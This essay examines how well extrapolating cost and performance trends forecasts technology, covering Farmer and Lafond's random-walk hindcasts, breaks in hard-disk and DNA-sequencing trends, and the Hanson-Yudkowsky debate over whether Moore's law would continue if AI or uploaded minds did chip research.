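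The similarity could also be a coincidence, although two unrelated technologies would rarely both improve as fast as hardware. Of the 51 technologies that Lafond and colleagues studied, only transistors, DRAM and hard disks got cheaper by more than a third each year. Laser diodes got 25% cheaper each year, and nothing else exceeded 12%. However, this comparison assumes that the algorithms in Hanson's examples are typical. If people noticed mainly the most successful ones, a coincidence is much more plausible.

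Hanson proposed a test of whether hardware progress drives algorithmic progress. By 2013, gains in step-by-step processor speed had slowed, while parallel computing was still improving quickly. If hardware drives algorithms, progress should slow for algorithms that work one step at a time and continue for those that run in parallel. A later slowdown in parallel hardware should then slow parallel algorithms by a comparable amount. If hardware and algorithms improved at similar rates by coincidence, algorithms could keep improving at their old pace after hardware slowed. If the two had a common cause, algorithms would slow along with hardware only if that cause had weakened, not if chips had merely reached a physical limit.

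## How accurate is it to extend the curve, and when does it fail?

A forecaster can extend a curve without knowing whether research, experience or something else drives the trend, and can check how wrong such forecasts usually are. Averaged over many technologies, the errors follow a fairly regular pattern, but a single technology can still end up far from its trend. Hard disks fell far behind their trend after about 2010, while DNA sequencing improved much faster than its trend from 2008.

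### A random walk with drift

The simplest method fits a straight line to the logarithm of cost and continues it. This treats every deviation as temporary, because the line stays where it is even if this year's cost lies 20% above it. Farmer and Lafond used a different model, the random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each year's cost builds on the previous year's, so shocks accumulate. If a shortage raises the cost by 20% this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 20%. The forecaster takes the latest cost and applies the average yearly change over the past m years.

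Such a forecast goes wrong partly because of future shocks. If shocks in different years are independent, their variances add up to K²τ after τ years. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only m yearly changes, which gives the estimate a variance of K²/m. An error in the drift repeats every year, so its contribution to the variance grows with τ². The total error in the logarithm of cost has the variance

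K²(τ + τ²/m).

For a hypothetical technology with K = 0.2 and m = 20, the variance after ten years is 0.04 × (10 + 5) = 0.6, so one standard deviation is 0.77, or a factor of about 2.2 in cost. After 30 years the variance is 0.04 × (30 + 45) = 3, and one standard deviation is a factor of about 5.65. Accumulated shocks cause two thirds of the variance at ten years, but the uncertain drift causes most of it at 30.

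Whether a factor of 5.65 is a large error depends on how fast the technology improves. If the cost halves every two years, the factor equals two and a half halvings, or five years of progress. The table applies the formula to Farmer and Lafond's estimates for five technologies.

| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | K | Typical error after ten years (one standard deviation) | The same error in years of progress |
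|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | factor of 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Hard disks | 44% | 0.32 | factor of 3.5 | 2.2 |
| DRAM | 36% | 0.38 | factor of 3.9 | 3.0 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | factor of 35 | 4.2 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | factor of 1.7 | 5.4 |

Technologies that improve faster also tend to be noisier. Across the sample, the noise, K, was roughly three quarters of the yearly drift. A forecast for transistors can therefore have a larger error in cost than one for solar panels, but a smaller error in the date when a given cost is reached.

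### What the hindcasts found

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate. The 13 they dropped include nuclear power, crude oil and cane sugar. They chose the 53 using each technology's full record, including years they then treated as unknown in the hindcasts. Their results therefore describe technologies that did improve over the long run, and a forecaster at the time could not have been sure that a given technology would.

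For each technology, they went back to every possible year, estimated the drift and K from six years of data, and forecast up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts in all. To make errors comparable across technologies as different as transistors and polystyrene, they divided each error by the technology's own estimate of K.

The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to autocorrelation, in which a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They corrected for it with one extra parameter, which they set at 0.63 to match the errors. Estimates from the individual technologies averaged about 0.25, a value they tested and rejected as too low. The correction raises the typical error in the hypothetical example from a factor of 2.2 to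 2.8 after ten years, and from 5.65 to more than 10 after 30.

The hindcasts also improved when Farmer and Lafond used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes. The improvement was roughly what one would expect if each technology's drift stayed constant. If the drift had kept changing, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. This is some of the best evidence that trends persist. However, forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to be too optimistic.

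There is less evidence about long horizons than the total of 6,391 forecasts suggests. Forecasts from neighbouring years share most of their data, and long records supply far more forecasts than short ones. By Farmer and Lafond's counting rule, American milk alone, with 79 years of data, accounts for about a fifth of the total. They used simulated data to allow for the overlap, and giving each technology equal weight did not change the overall pattern. But only nine of the 53 records are long enough for even one 20-year hindcast, and of those nine, only transistors and DRAM are computing hardware.

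### Does a good average record help with one technology?

Several of the 53 technologies went through structural breaks. The model has no term for these breaks, but the hindcasts covered the periods when they occurred, so the pooled errors include their effects. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks are neither frequent nor severe enough to make forecasting impossible.

That conclusion holds for someone who forecasts many technologies and knows only their past costs. Similarly, a life insurer can predict fairly well how many of its customers will die this year, but if it learns that one has a serious illness, the average is no longer the best estimate for that person. Evidence that a technology is approaching a physical limit should change its forecast in the same way.

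Pooling can also hide differences between kinds of technology. Error bands that contain 95% of all outcomes might contain 99% of outcomes for chemicals but only 80% for hardware. Farmer and Lafond assume that all technologies follow the same kind of random process, with different values of drift and K. They call this a bold assumption, and most of their records are too short to test it for each technology separately.

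Detailed knowledge does not guarantee a better forecast. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. They recommend using expert opinion and extrapolation side by side.

### Hard disks after 2010

A hard disk stores each bit in a tiny magnetized region, and its density is the number of bits it stores per square inch. According to Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit/sq. in*, density grew an average of 41% a year from 1957 to 2015, about the rate of Moore's law. Engineers call this trend Kryder's law, after Mark Kryder, former chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate.

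Growth has been faster than the average in some periods and slower in others. In The Technium's *Was Moore’s Law Inevitable?*, Kevin Kelly reports that IBM controlled the leading patents and held growth to about 25% a year until competitors began to catch up. IBM then ordered its engineers to deliver 60% a year, and by the late 1990s the rate exceeded 100%. Annual growth has been in single digits since about 2010, according to the Computer History Museum's *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives*.

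Many people expected the old pace to last. *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009) reported a calculation by Kryder and his student Chang Soo Kim that, if it did, a two-disk drive holding more than 14 terabytes would cost about $40 in 2020, or about 0.3 cents per gigabyte. Backblaze's *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* reports that the storage company was still paying 1.4 cents per gigabyte in November 2022.

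Forecasters kept predicting a recovery after growth in hard drive density had slowed. eWeek's *Video, Audio Storage Requirements to Boost Hard Drive Density* reported a forecast of 1,800 gigabits per square inch by 2016, up from 744 in 2011, but drives had only just reached 1,000 by 2015. An industry roadmap described in AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014) projected growth of 30% a year and 10,000 gigabits per square inch by 2025. In a presentation to storage developers, Khan (2025) expected drives to reach that density around 2040.

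Disk prices began to fall more slowly in 2010, according to David Rosenthal, who models the cost of long-term storage (DSHR's Blog, 2017). The floods that struck Thailand in October 2011 therefore did not start the slowdown, although they destroyed 40% of the world's disk manufacturing capacity and prices jumped. By 2014 storage cost more than seven times what the earlier trend implied. Rosenthal and Preeti Gupta then projected that prices would fall by 10% to 20% a year, and they fell by about 16% a year from 2013 to 2017. Farmer and Lafond had found that longer records usually give better forecasts. Rosenthal and Gupta did well by abandoning the 30-year record, because after a break in the trend most of a long record describes conditions that no longer hold.

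Backblaze's price per gigabyte of hard disk storage fell about eightfold between January 2009 and November 2022. At the 44% annual decline in Farmer and Lafond's data, it would have fallen about 3,000-fold. By the error formula, even with the correction for autocorrelation, that gap is nearly three standard deviations, which should happen in fewer than one in a hundred forecasts. The comparison is rough because it joins two sets of prices, and hard disks were chosen as an example because their trend broke. Still, a disk buyer who relied on the pooled record in 2009 would have been far too confident in the forecast.

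Physicists had given a better warning of the limit on how densely drives can store data. Smaller magnetic regions are less stable, and below a certain size heat alone can flip them and corrupt the data. A harder magnetic material resists flipping, but the drive's write head can't produce a strong enough field to record on it. *The Evolution and Revolutions in Disk Drive Recording*, an IEEE Magnetics Society abstract written when drives stored about 300 gigabits per square inch, predicted that growth of 30% to 40% a year would soon bring the existing method to its limit of about 1,000 gigabits per square inch. By 2023 the method had nearly reached its limit, which the Computer History Museum puts at about 1,200.

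Stanley Charap had given a similar warning in the mid-1990s, when he calculated that data would begin to decay at about 40 gigabits per square inch. Engineers passed that density by changing the shape of the magnetized regions and then magnetizing them at right angles to the disk. Both calculations were correct for the method in use at the time, but only the earlier method was replaced in time.

The next replacement was heat-assisted recording, in which a laser briefly heats each spot so that a weaker field can write to it. A 2008 Seagate roadmap showed this method beginning to take over around 2009, but by 2013 no manufacturer had shipped such a drive (DSHR's Blog, 2013). Selected customers received samples in 2022. A forecaster could have used the physics to identify the density at which problems would arise, but not to predict how long the engineering would take, and the companies doing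 that work were too optimistic.

Kryder's own forecast shows how hard it is to use such knowledge. He had led the project that confirmed Charap's limit, yet he and Kim expected flash memory, the main rival to disks, to stop shrinking before 2020. Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn reported in *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* (2017) that flash density was growing 33% a year with no sign of slowing, while disk density had grown by an average of 14% a year over eight years.

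### DNA sequencing after 2008

The cost of reading DNA, by contrast, dropped below its earlier trend. Until late 2007, cost data from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) reflect an established method, Sanger sequencing. In January 2008 the institute's sequencing centres switched to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments in parallel, and costs began to fall much faster than they would have under Moore's law.

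Sequencing a human-sized genome cost about $10 million in 2004, according to NHGRI. Physics Today reported that the cost was below $40,000 by September 2010. The cost therefore fell 250-fold in about six years, whereas halving every two years would have reduced it only eightfold.

A random walk fitted only to the steady Sanger years would have given a small K and a narrow band around the forecast. The large K of 0.83 in Farmer and Lafond's table comes from a record that includes the break. The sequencing method, like the slope of Haavelmo's road, hadn't varied during the earlier years, so its effect couldn't be estimated from those years' data.

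In this case, there were early signs in the drivers that the trend might change. In 2004 NHGRI began funding new sequencing technologies, aiming to cut the cost of a genome to $100,000 within five years and later to $1,000. A forecaster who followed the grants would have known that several teams were trying to replace the sequencing method that had produced the trend. The forecaster could not have known that the teams would succeed, since the disk industry had equally ambitious targets and missed them. The reasonable forecast in 2004 would have kept the old trend as one possibility and given a much faster fall a substantial probability.

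### Aircraft and rockets

Kelly retells a story in which extrapolation was more accurate than the experts. In 1953 the US Air Force plotted the speed of the fastest vehicles since the Wright brothers. The curve implied that a machine could reach orbital speed within four years, and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957.

The story comes second-hand, from the writer Damien Broderick. A plain exponential also doesn't produce this forecast. By Kelly's figures, the speed record rose from 6.8 km/h in 1903 to 1,215 km/h in 1953, an average of 10.9% a year. At that rate, vehicles would have reached orbital speed, about 28,000 km/h, around 1983. The Air Force's curve must have bent upwards, and a forecaster who allows a curve to bend can produce very different forecasts by choosing how it bends.

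The forecast's accuracy also depends on what counts as a vehicle, because it was too low for rockets and much too high for aircraft. At the same 10.9% a year, the aircraft record would have reached about 13,000 km/h by 1976. The actual record has stayed near 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for a faster kind of aircraft.

Progress along the way was also uneven. The *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a research group interested in AI forecasting, found that the airspeed record rose by about 16 miles per hour a year before 1956 and by 129 afterwards.

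Rockets caused an even sharper break in the trend for how fast an army could send a weapon across the Atlantic. The fastest aircraft in the record flew at 288 knots in 1945, and the first intercontinental missile reached about 10,000 in 1957, which AI Impacts counts as roughly 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains why the jump was predictable. An unpowered missile has to leave the atmosphere at about 7,000 knots to coast across even the shortest stretch of the ocean. Slower rockets therefore never entered the record, and the first one that could cross was bound to be far faster than any aircraft. Anyone who tracked the speed of rockets separately could have estimated when this would happen.

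### Memory prices in 2025 and 2026

Memory prices rose steeply in late 2025 and 2026, as builders of AI data centres competed for the available chips. Given Farmer and Lafond's estimates for DRAM, the price should rise in about one year out of eight, so a rise alone would not be a break in the trend. A doubling within a year, however, would be three standard deviations above the forecast.

The random walk forecasts prices poorly during a shortage because it treats every shock as permanent. A shortage raises the price without making chips harder to produce, and high prices encourage manufacturers to expand. DRAM prices returned to their trend within a few years of the surge in demand in the early 1990s. A forecaster who knew that demand had caused the rise would therefore expect some of it to reverse, but new factories take years to build, so a buyer who needs memory this year would still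 pay the high price. Orders from data centres could have given some warning of a shortage, but little indication of its size.

### How often do trends jump?

AI Impacts tried to count sudden jumps across many kinds of technology. Its researchers measured each jump by how many years early it came. If a record stands at 600 units, grows by two units a year and reaches 800 after five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is worth 95 years. They also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out. They examined 38 trends, with these results:

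| Size of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 10 years, from a clear trend | 20 | 16 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| At least 100 years, from a clear trend | 14 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 jumps in the last row, because a single event can affect several trends. These events include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump each year, yet these jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress.

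AI Impacts (2019) went looking for jumps, so its sample overstates how common they are. The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of possible cases, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora, and they treat their results as a loose upper limit on how often similar trends jump. Even in this sample, progress in chess programs, particle accelerators and the data capacity of transatlantic cables was smooth.

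For computing hardware, the counts are less reassuring than they look. Measuring jumps in years makes them seem large in slow trends and small in fast ones. If chip density doubles every two years, a ten-year jump requires a sudden 32-fold increase, and a 100-year jump requires an increase by a factor of about a million billion. A sudden tenfold improvement in chips would transform the industry but would not appear in the table. The study also counts only jumps ahead of the trend, so it excludes slowdowns like the one in hard disks.

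The size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against a linear or exponential trend, it was about 400 years early. But the size of large warships had been accelerating, and measured against a curve that allows for this, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. That curve also implied infinitely large ships within about the same time.

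Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends changed their growth rate sharply at least once, and that in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. This is Grace's most useful finding for forecasters, because it suggests that the old growth rate may no longer hold after a sudden advance. Grace describes it as a quick observation that needs checking.

### "Every exponential becomes an S-curve"

Some past predictions of the end of Moore's law were too early. Kelly notes that IBM scientists gave the law ten more years in 1978 and again in 1988. Moore himself expected it to end at a feature size of 250 nanometres, which manufacturers passed in 1997. In 2009 Carl Anderson of IBM said the end was near, citing railways, cars and aircraft. His argument was a common objection to extrapolation, that exponential growth can't last and must eventually flatten into an S-curve.

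The mathematics explains why such dates are hard to get right. A standard S-curve has the formula

N(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the time at which N reaches half the ceiling. Its growth rate at any moment is

r × (1 − N/L).

When a quantity is at 1% of its ceiling, its growth rate is still 99% of the initial rate, and at 10% of the ceiling it is 90%. If r is 0.35 a year, getting from 1% to 10% takes about seven years, and the growth rate falls only from about 0.35 to 0.315. Yearly shocks with a K of 0.2 would hide a change that small. About six years later, the quantity reaches half its ceiling and the growth rate has halved, which is much easier to see, but only one more doubling remains. A forecaster can learn almost nothing about L from the early part of the curve and has to find it another way, as physicists did when they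 calculated how small a stable magnetic region can be.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ("sigmoid" is another name for an S-curve), published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that exponential growth always ends but argues that this doesn't tell us when. He collects forecasts in which growth levelled off too soon, including years of official projections for solar power. He also cites a team at the Wharton business school that fitted curves to a measure of AI capabilities in early 2026 and predicted that growth would level off. By Alexander's account, the next AI model released did better than they had predicted.

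Alexander picked these examples because they failed, just as Anderson picked railways and aircraft because they had levelled off. Neither list shows how often a forecast of a slowdown comes true. Farmer and Lafond found that long-range forecasts tend to be too optimistic, but this gives the S-curve side only a little support because few of their records are long enough to show the tendency.

### Using a trend's age to predict its end

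Alexander prefers to forecast a trend by modeling the process behind it. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can predict when an epidemic will slow. For someone without such a model, he proposes Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has.

The rule follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. We are then as likely to be in the first tenth of it as in the last. If the trend is a years old, it will continue for at least s more years only if the part already past is no more than a/(a + s) of the whole. The chance of that is

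a / (a + s).

Setting s equal to a gives a probability of one half, so the median forecast for a trend's remaining life is its present age. Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. The chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%, as he says. He says that the remaining life equals the present age "on average", but this is true only of the median, because the formula gives an infinite mean.

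The result depends heavily on the start date chosen for the trend. Counting from the first drive, the growth of disk density was about 54 years old in 2010, which gives an 8% chance of a break within five years. Counting from IBM's switch to faster growth around 1991 raises the chance to 21%. For AI, Alexander admits that 2019 is a somewhat arbitrary start date and mentions 2017 as an alternative. The computing trend might likewise begin with the machines of the 1940s, the first chips or the latest change of pace.

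People also don't look at trends at random moments. They may start to ask when a trend will end because engineers have reported trouble, in which case the end is more likely to be near than the rule implies. Or they may notice a trend when it has only just taken off, in which case it is likely to last longer than the rule implies. Alexander himself doubts the assumed distribution and asks what it even means for AI. He also does not test the rule against past trends, as Farmer and Lafond did with theirs.

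The most serious problem with Lindy's law is that a trend's long history can mean it is closer to ending. The law makes sense if each year carries a fixed but unknown risk of a break, because a long history is then evidence that the risk is low. It fails when progress uses up a limited amount of room for improvement. Each doubling of disk density brought the magnetic regions closer to the size at which heat would erase them, leaving less room for further growth. Drives were at 744 gigabits per square inch in 2011, so growth of 40% a year would have reached the predicted limit of 1,000 in less than a year. Lindy's law would have given the trend an even chance of lasting until the 2060s.

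## Would the trend survive AI doing the chip research?

Hard disks and DNA sequencing departed from their old trends even though human engineers did the work throughout. Some forecasts extend Moore's law into a period when machines more capable than any engineer would do that work. Kurzweil has extended the same trend through this change. Yudkowsky expects progress to speed up but won't say by how much. Hanson also expects a speed-up and estimates its size from economic history.

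### Kurzweil's line

Yudkowsky says he asked Kurzweil in 2001 about a graph of Moore's law, on which a single line ran through the dates when $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain, a thousand brains and a billion brains. Getting from a thousand to a billion takes 20 doublings, or 30 years at 18 months each. Yudkowsky asked whether a pace set by human engineers could still apply once machines had so much more computing power than a person. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines were what would keep Moore's law going. He took the trend as given and assumed that the machines would help chipmakers as much as the trend required.

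A defender could add that Moore's law, in the broad sense, has continued through several kinds of hardware, while nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the trend might seem the safer basis for prediction. Yudkowsky supplies this argument himself and notes that Kurzweil didn't make it. He recounts the exchange from memory, couldn't find the exact graph again, and warns against treating an impromptu answer as Kurzweil's permanent view.

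### A change in the causes

Yudkowsky developed his objection in late 2008, during a debate with Hanson about how quickly AI might improve itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts. The two men disagreed most about whether a single AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson gave this less than a 1% chance and thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%.

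In his post "The Weak Inside View", Yudkowsky matches forecasting methods to types of problems. If every part of a problem is precisely predictable, people can calculate an outcome that nobody has seen before, such as the path of the first moon rocket. If a case closely resembles many earlier ones and unforeseen trouble is common, they do better to take the outside view and expect a similar result. But when the underlying causes change, people disagree about which earlier cases are similar. Yudkowsky then recommends a "weak inside view", which means thinking through the causes and drawing only loose conclusions, and only where the arguments strongly favor one side.

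Yudkowsky considers a forecast superficial if it extends a pattern in outcomes past a change in the causes that produced the pattern. If the pace of Moore's law depends partly on how fast human engineers think, then extending it past the arrival of superintelligence is superficial in this sense. This argument is close to the Lucas critique, but it concerns engineers rather than governments and workers. By the same criterion, a graph can be a good basis for some forecasts and not others. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't bet against someone who extended Moore's law from 2008 to 2015.

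That short extension worked well for transistor counts but badly for much else. The number of transistors on a processor kept doubling about every two years until 2015, although the 18-month doubling in Yudkowsky's examples would have overestimated it by a factor of about two over the seven years. The trends in step-by-step processing speed, transistor cost and hard disk density had all weakened or broken by about 2010. These measures are relevant because Yudkowsky used "Moore's Law" for the whole family of exponential trends, including disk space, as he explained in a comment under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another of his posts from the debate.

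Replacing human engineers with AI is therefore only one of the changes that could alter a trend. Disk designers in 2012 thought at the same speed as those in 2005, but they were much closer to a physical limit.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

*Sustained Strong Recursion* calculates what could happen if the engineers did change. Yudkowsky imagines that the researchers are uploads, human minds running as software, and that they run on the chips they design. Each time the chips double in speed, the researchers think twice as fast.

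Let y be the time that passes for the researchers, in months, and t the time on an ordinary calendar. Suppose chip speed doubles every 18 months of the researchers' own time:

speed = 2^(y/18).

For human researchers y and t are the same, and this is the familiar trend. For uploads, y grows at the speed of the chips, so

dy/dt = 2^(y/18).

Yudkowsky measures time in units that turn this into dy/dt = e^y, with the solution y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant. In months, starting from a speed of 1, the result is

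speed = 1 / (1 − t/26),

where 26 is 18 divided by the natural logarithm of 2. The speed reaches infinity after 26 months.

In 2013 he also gave a simpler version in which the doublings take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and so on, adding up to 36 months. In this version the researchers wait for a full doubling before moving to new chips, while in the equation they benefit from every small improvement immediately.

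| Doublings of speed | Human researchers | Uploads that upgrade at each doubling | Uploads that upgrade continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | 18 months | 13 months |
| 2 | 36 months | 27 months | 19.5 months |
| 3 | 54 months | 31.5 months | 22.7 months |
| 4 | 72 months | 33.8 months | 24.3 months |
| Infinitely many | never | 36 months | 26 months |

We can't tell from the record of Moore's law whether progress follows the calendar or the time researchers experience, because human thinking speed, like the slope of Haavelmo's road, has never varied. Yudkowsky favors researchers' time because it is hard to see how the Earth's movement around the Sun could cause progress in chips.

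The method also works for other trends. If human researchers made chips faster by the same amount every year, uploads would turn that linear growth into exponential growth. If human researchers got stuck for ten years, uploads running 100 times as fast would be stuck for about five weeks. The infinity comes from starting with an exponential trend and assuming it never ends.

### What faster thinking can't speed up

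Yudkowsky calls the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". It assumes that chips haven't reached a physical limit and that robots and sensors speed up along with the researchers. It also assumes that the customers who buy the chips and the investors who pay for the factories run on the chips themselves. He leaves out copying researchers or making them more intelligent, which he thinks would matter more than speed. He also doesn't believe in infinite speed, since no known physics allows infinite computation in a finite time.

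The result depends mostly on the assumption about robots and factories. Suppose that nine of the 18 months go on building equipment and running experiments that faster thought can't shorten. The first doubling still takes 18 months, the second takes 13.5 and the third 11.25, but no doubling can take less than nine. Progress approaches twice its original speed instead of accelerating without limit. If the fixed part is only a tenth of the cycle, the limit is 1.8 months per doubling, or ten times the original speed.

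Yudkowsky's most vivid argument for a speed-up applies only to the time researchers spend thinking. Neurons are slow, and he calculates that physics would allow a mind to run a million times as fast as a human one. Such a mind would do 18 months of thinking in 47 seconds. It would be very odd if it still took exactly 18 months to design the next chip, but building a factory would take longer than 47 seconds.

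Yudkowsky's 2013 paper discusses how far laboratory equipment would hold back researchers who could think faster. Astronomers and particle physicists already schedule their instruments around the clock, so doubling the speed of their thoughts would do little to speed up their work. Many other laboratories close overnight so that people can sleep, which suggests that thinking is what limits their progress. If equipment became the main obstacle, investment would move towards faster equipment. But building it takes time, and Yudkowsky compares the wait to the delayed neutrons in the first nuclear reactor. Only about 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed, but they slowed the reaction so much that it took two minutes to double. Without them, the same rate of multiplication would have doubled it every tenth of a second.

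By then he no longer expected Moore's law to matter much in an AI takeoff. An AI could improve its own software or spread to existing computers much sooner than anyone could build a new generation of chips. He kept the calculation as a simple illustration of feedback.

### Computers already help to design chips

Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter in the debate, thought the feedback was nothing new. Engineers already use computers to design better computers, so the historical trend already includes the benefit.

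To test this, Yudkowsky imagined Intel's engineers in 2008 using only computers from 1998, or using computers from 2018 in sealed boxes so that they couldn't copy the technology. He guessed that little would change, with chips doubling every 19 months in the first case and every 17 in the second. On that guess, a roughly hundredfold increase in computing power would speed up progress by only 6%. He compared this weak feedback to a person with a salary of $100,000 who buys a bond and spends the $500 interest every year. Their income rises once, whereas reinvesting the interest would make it grow exponentially. The uploads have strong feedback, because receiving chips six doublings ahead of their own would make progress 64 times as fast.

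A commenter named Jed, who said he had worked at Intel and run its AI lab for chip manufacturing, thought the guess was wrong. Engineers need physically realistic simulations to find the parts of a chip that limit its speed, and better simulations let them work with smaller safety margins. He estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, Intel could complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster. He cautiously assumed no effect on manufacturing processes, which require many physical experiments and determine how many transistors fit on a chip. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't known how much Intel relied on physics simulations.

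Jed's estimate is one person's recollection, and he assumed that the number of transistors might not rise much faster even if chip designs improved faster. Tyler's broader point was that Intel's chips help people all over the world write software and build equipment that Intel later uses. Yudkowsky's test misses this because changing only the computers inside Intel would leave most of that help in place.

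If Tyler and Jed are right, the upload calculation has a flaw. Computers used to get faster relative to the people using them, but uploads would speed up together with their computers, so a simulation that felt like a night on old chips would still feel like a night on new ones. If each new chip also took twice as much computation to simulate, the work would take longer and longer in the researchers' subjective time. If simulation took up the whole design cycle, doing twice the computation on chips twice as fast would still take 18 calendar months, so chip speed would keep doubling every 18 months, as on Kurzweil's graph.

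Jed said that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, which fits this picture. But he also said engineers were held up by how quickly they could write and change their programs, which uploads would do faster. Time spent on computation is best treated like time spent on equipment, as a limit on how much progress can speed up. Nobody in the debate measured how much of the design cycle it takes up.

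### Could chips get harder to improve at the same rate?

Kurzweil also suggested in 2001 that the problems might get harder as fast as the machines got smarter. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect such a match. It would be a coincidence if chips became much harder to improve just when AI started working on them.

A steady rise in difficulty is more plausible than a sudden one, and chip research did get harder throughout the history of Moore's law. But for density to keep doubling on the same schedule in the upload scenario, each doubling would have to take twice as much thought as the one before. Bloom and colleagues' main estimate is that each doubling took only about 14% more researchers than the last. That estimate doesn't count improvements in the researchers' computers. If better tools contributed more to each doubling, the real increase in difficulty was larger than 14%, and Tyler's objection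 makes Kurzweil's reply somewhat more believable.

Yudkowsky argues that if difficulty rose steeply enough to prevent an intelligence explosion, human engineers should have achieved less than exponential growth, but their growth was exponential. This would follow if the same number of engineers had always worked with the same tools. But the industry kept hiring and its computers kept improving, so steeply rising difficulty is compatible with the past. Yudkowsky mentions Intel's growing investment elsewhere in the paper, but the only input to his equation is time.

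The pace might also depend on what customers will pay for. If Intel adjusts its research to reach a fixed rate of improvement, as in the feedback hypothesis, it might respond to faster researchers by employing fewer of them. Competition makes this less likely, because a rival could use the same researchers to get ahead.

### Have people done better by trusting the graph?

A commenter on "The Weak Inside View" defended extrapolation, claiming that people who planned for progress faster or slower than Moore's law had failed, while those who relied on the graph had succeeded. His examples of failure were the hypertext project Xanadu and the computer company Star Bridge. He didn't expect Moore's law to last forever, but he saw no date after which another method would be more reliable.

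Yudkowsky replied by following the graph past the point where $1,000 buys a billion times the computing power of a human brain. On the graph, computers would become only about a hundred times faster over the next ten years, even though a mind running a million times as fast as a human one would have ten million years to think in that time. He admitted that he didn't know how to take the argument further.

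Two failed projects are a very small sample, and the commenter may have remembered them because they failed. More importantly, human engineers did the work in both cases. Such cases can be evidence that outsiders rarely predict human progress better than the trend does, which Yudkowsky had largely accepted for the years up to 2015. But we can't infer from them what would happen to the trend if AI did the research.

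The most relevant evidence would be cases where a trend's causes had changed and extrapolating the trend gave a different forecast from reasoning about its causes. Yudkowsky asked for such cases in 2008 and couldn't think of any, but by 2013 he was using the Phillips curve as one. Reasoning about causes also succeeded in Moore's 1975 forecast, but it failed in the 20 GHz projection.

### Hanson's growth jumps

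Hanson applies the outside view to the whole economy. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes two million years of world output as a combination of three successive periods of exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. According to his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past 7,000 years and about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution, a 60-fold increase in the growth rate. The Foresight Institute's summary of his work puts the earlier increase, from hunting to farming, at about 250-fold.

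Econlib (2008) quotes Hanson as expecting the world economy to double in a week to a month if another jump of similar size followed. But dividing 15 years by 60 gives about three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks, so even the simple version of the forecast is uncertain by a factor of three. Yudkowsky gives Hanson's range as a month to a year.

The forecast is also based on only two earlier jumps, and the growth figures for early periods come partly from population estimates. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* instead lists how long each doubling took. Starting from the year 0, the doublings took roughly 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, and later ones took 20 years or more. This looks more like gradual acceleration followed by a slowdown than a jump between two steady rates. Until 1975, the curve resembles the one in Yudkowsky's upload calculation.

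Hanson told Yudkowsky there was a chance of between a quarter and a half that his series wouldn't continue roughly as before. He explains the pattern by saying that innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, but a larger economy can explore more ideas, which speeds it up. A commenter on *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, complained that a jump "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction. The commenter also quoted another of Hanson's papers, which models an economy with machine intelligence and finds growth of 45% a year. At that rate output doubles in about a year and a half, many times slower than the pace Hanson gets from the historical jumps.

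### Ideas tested on familiar cases

Hanson mainly objects to how Yudkowsky reasons. He argues that new concepts for the distant future are easy to invent but very hard to evaluate, so we should rely on concepts that have already proved useful in cases we know well. He preferred the concepts economists use to study growth, which had helped explain many different events, to the ones Yudkowsky had worked out himself, which few others had tried. Hanson found the upload calculation too stark because it leaves out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. He repeats the general advice in a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, and calls it his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

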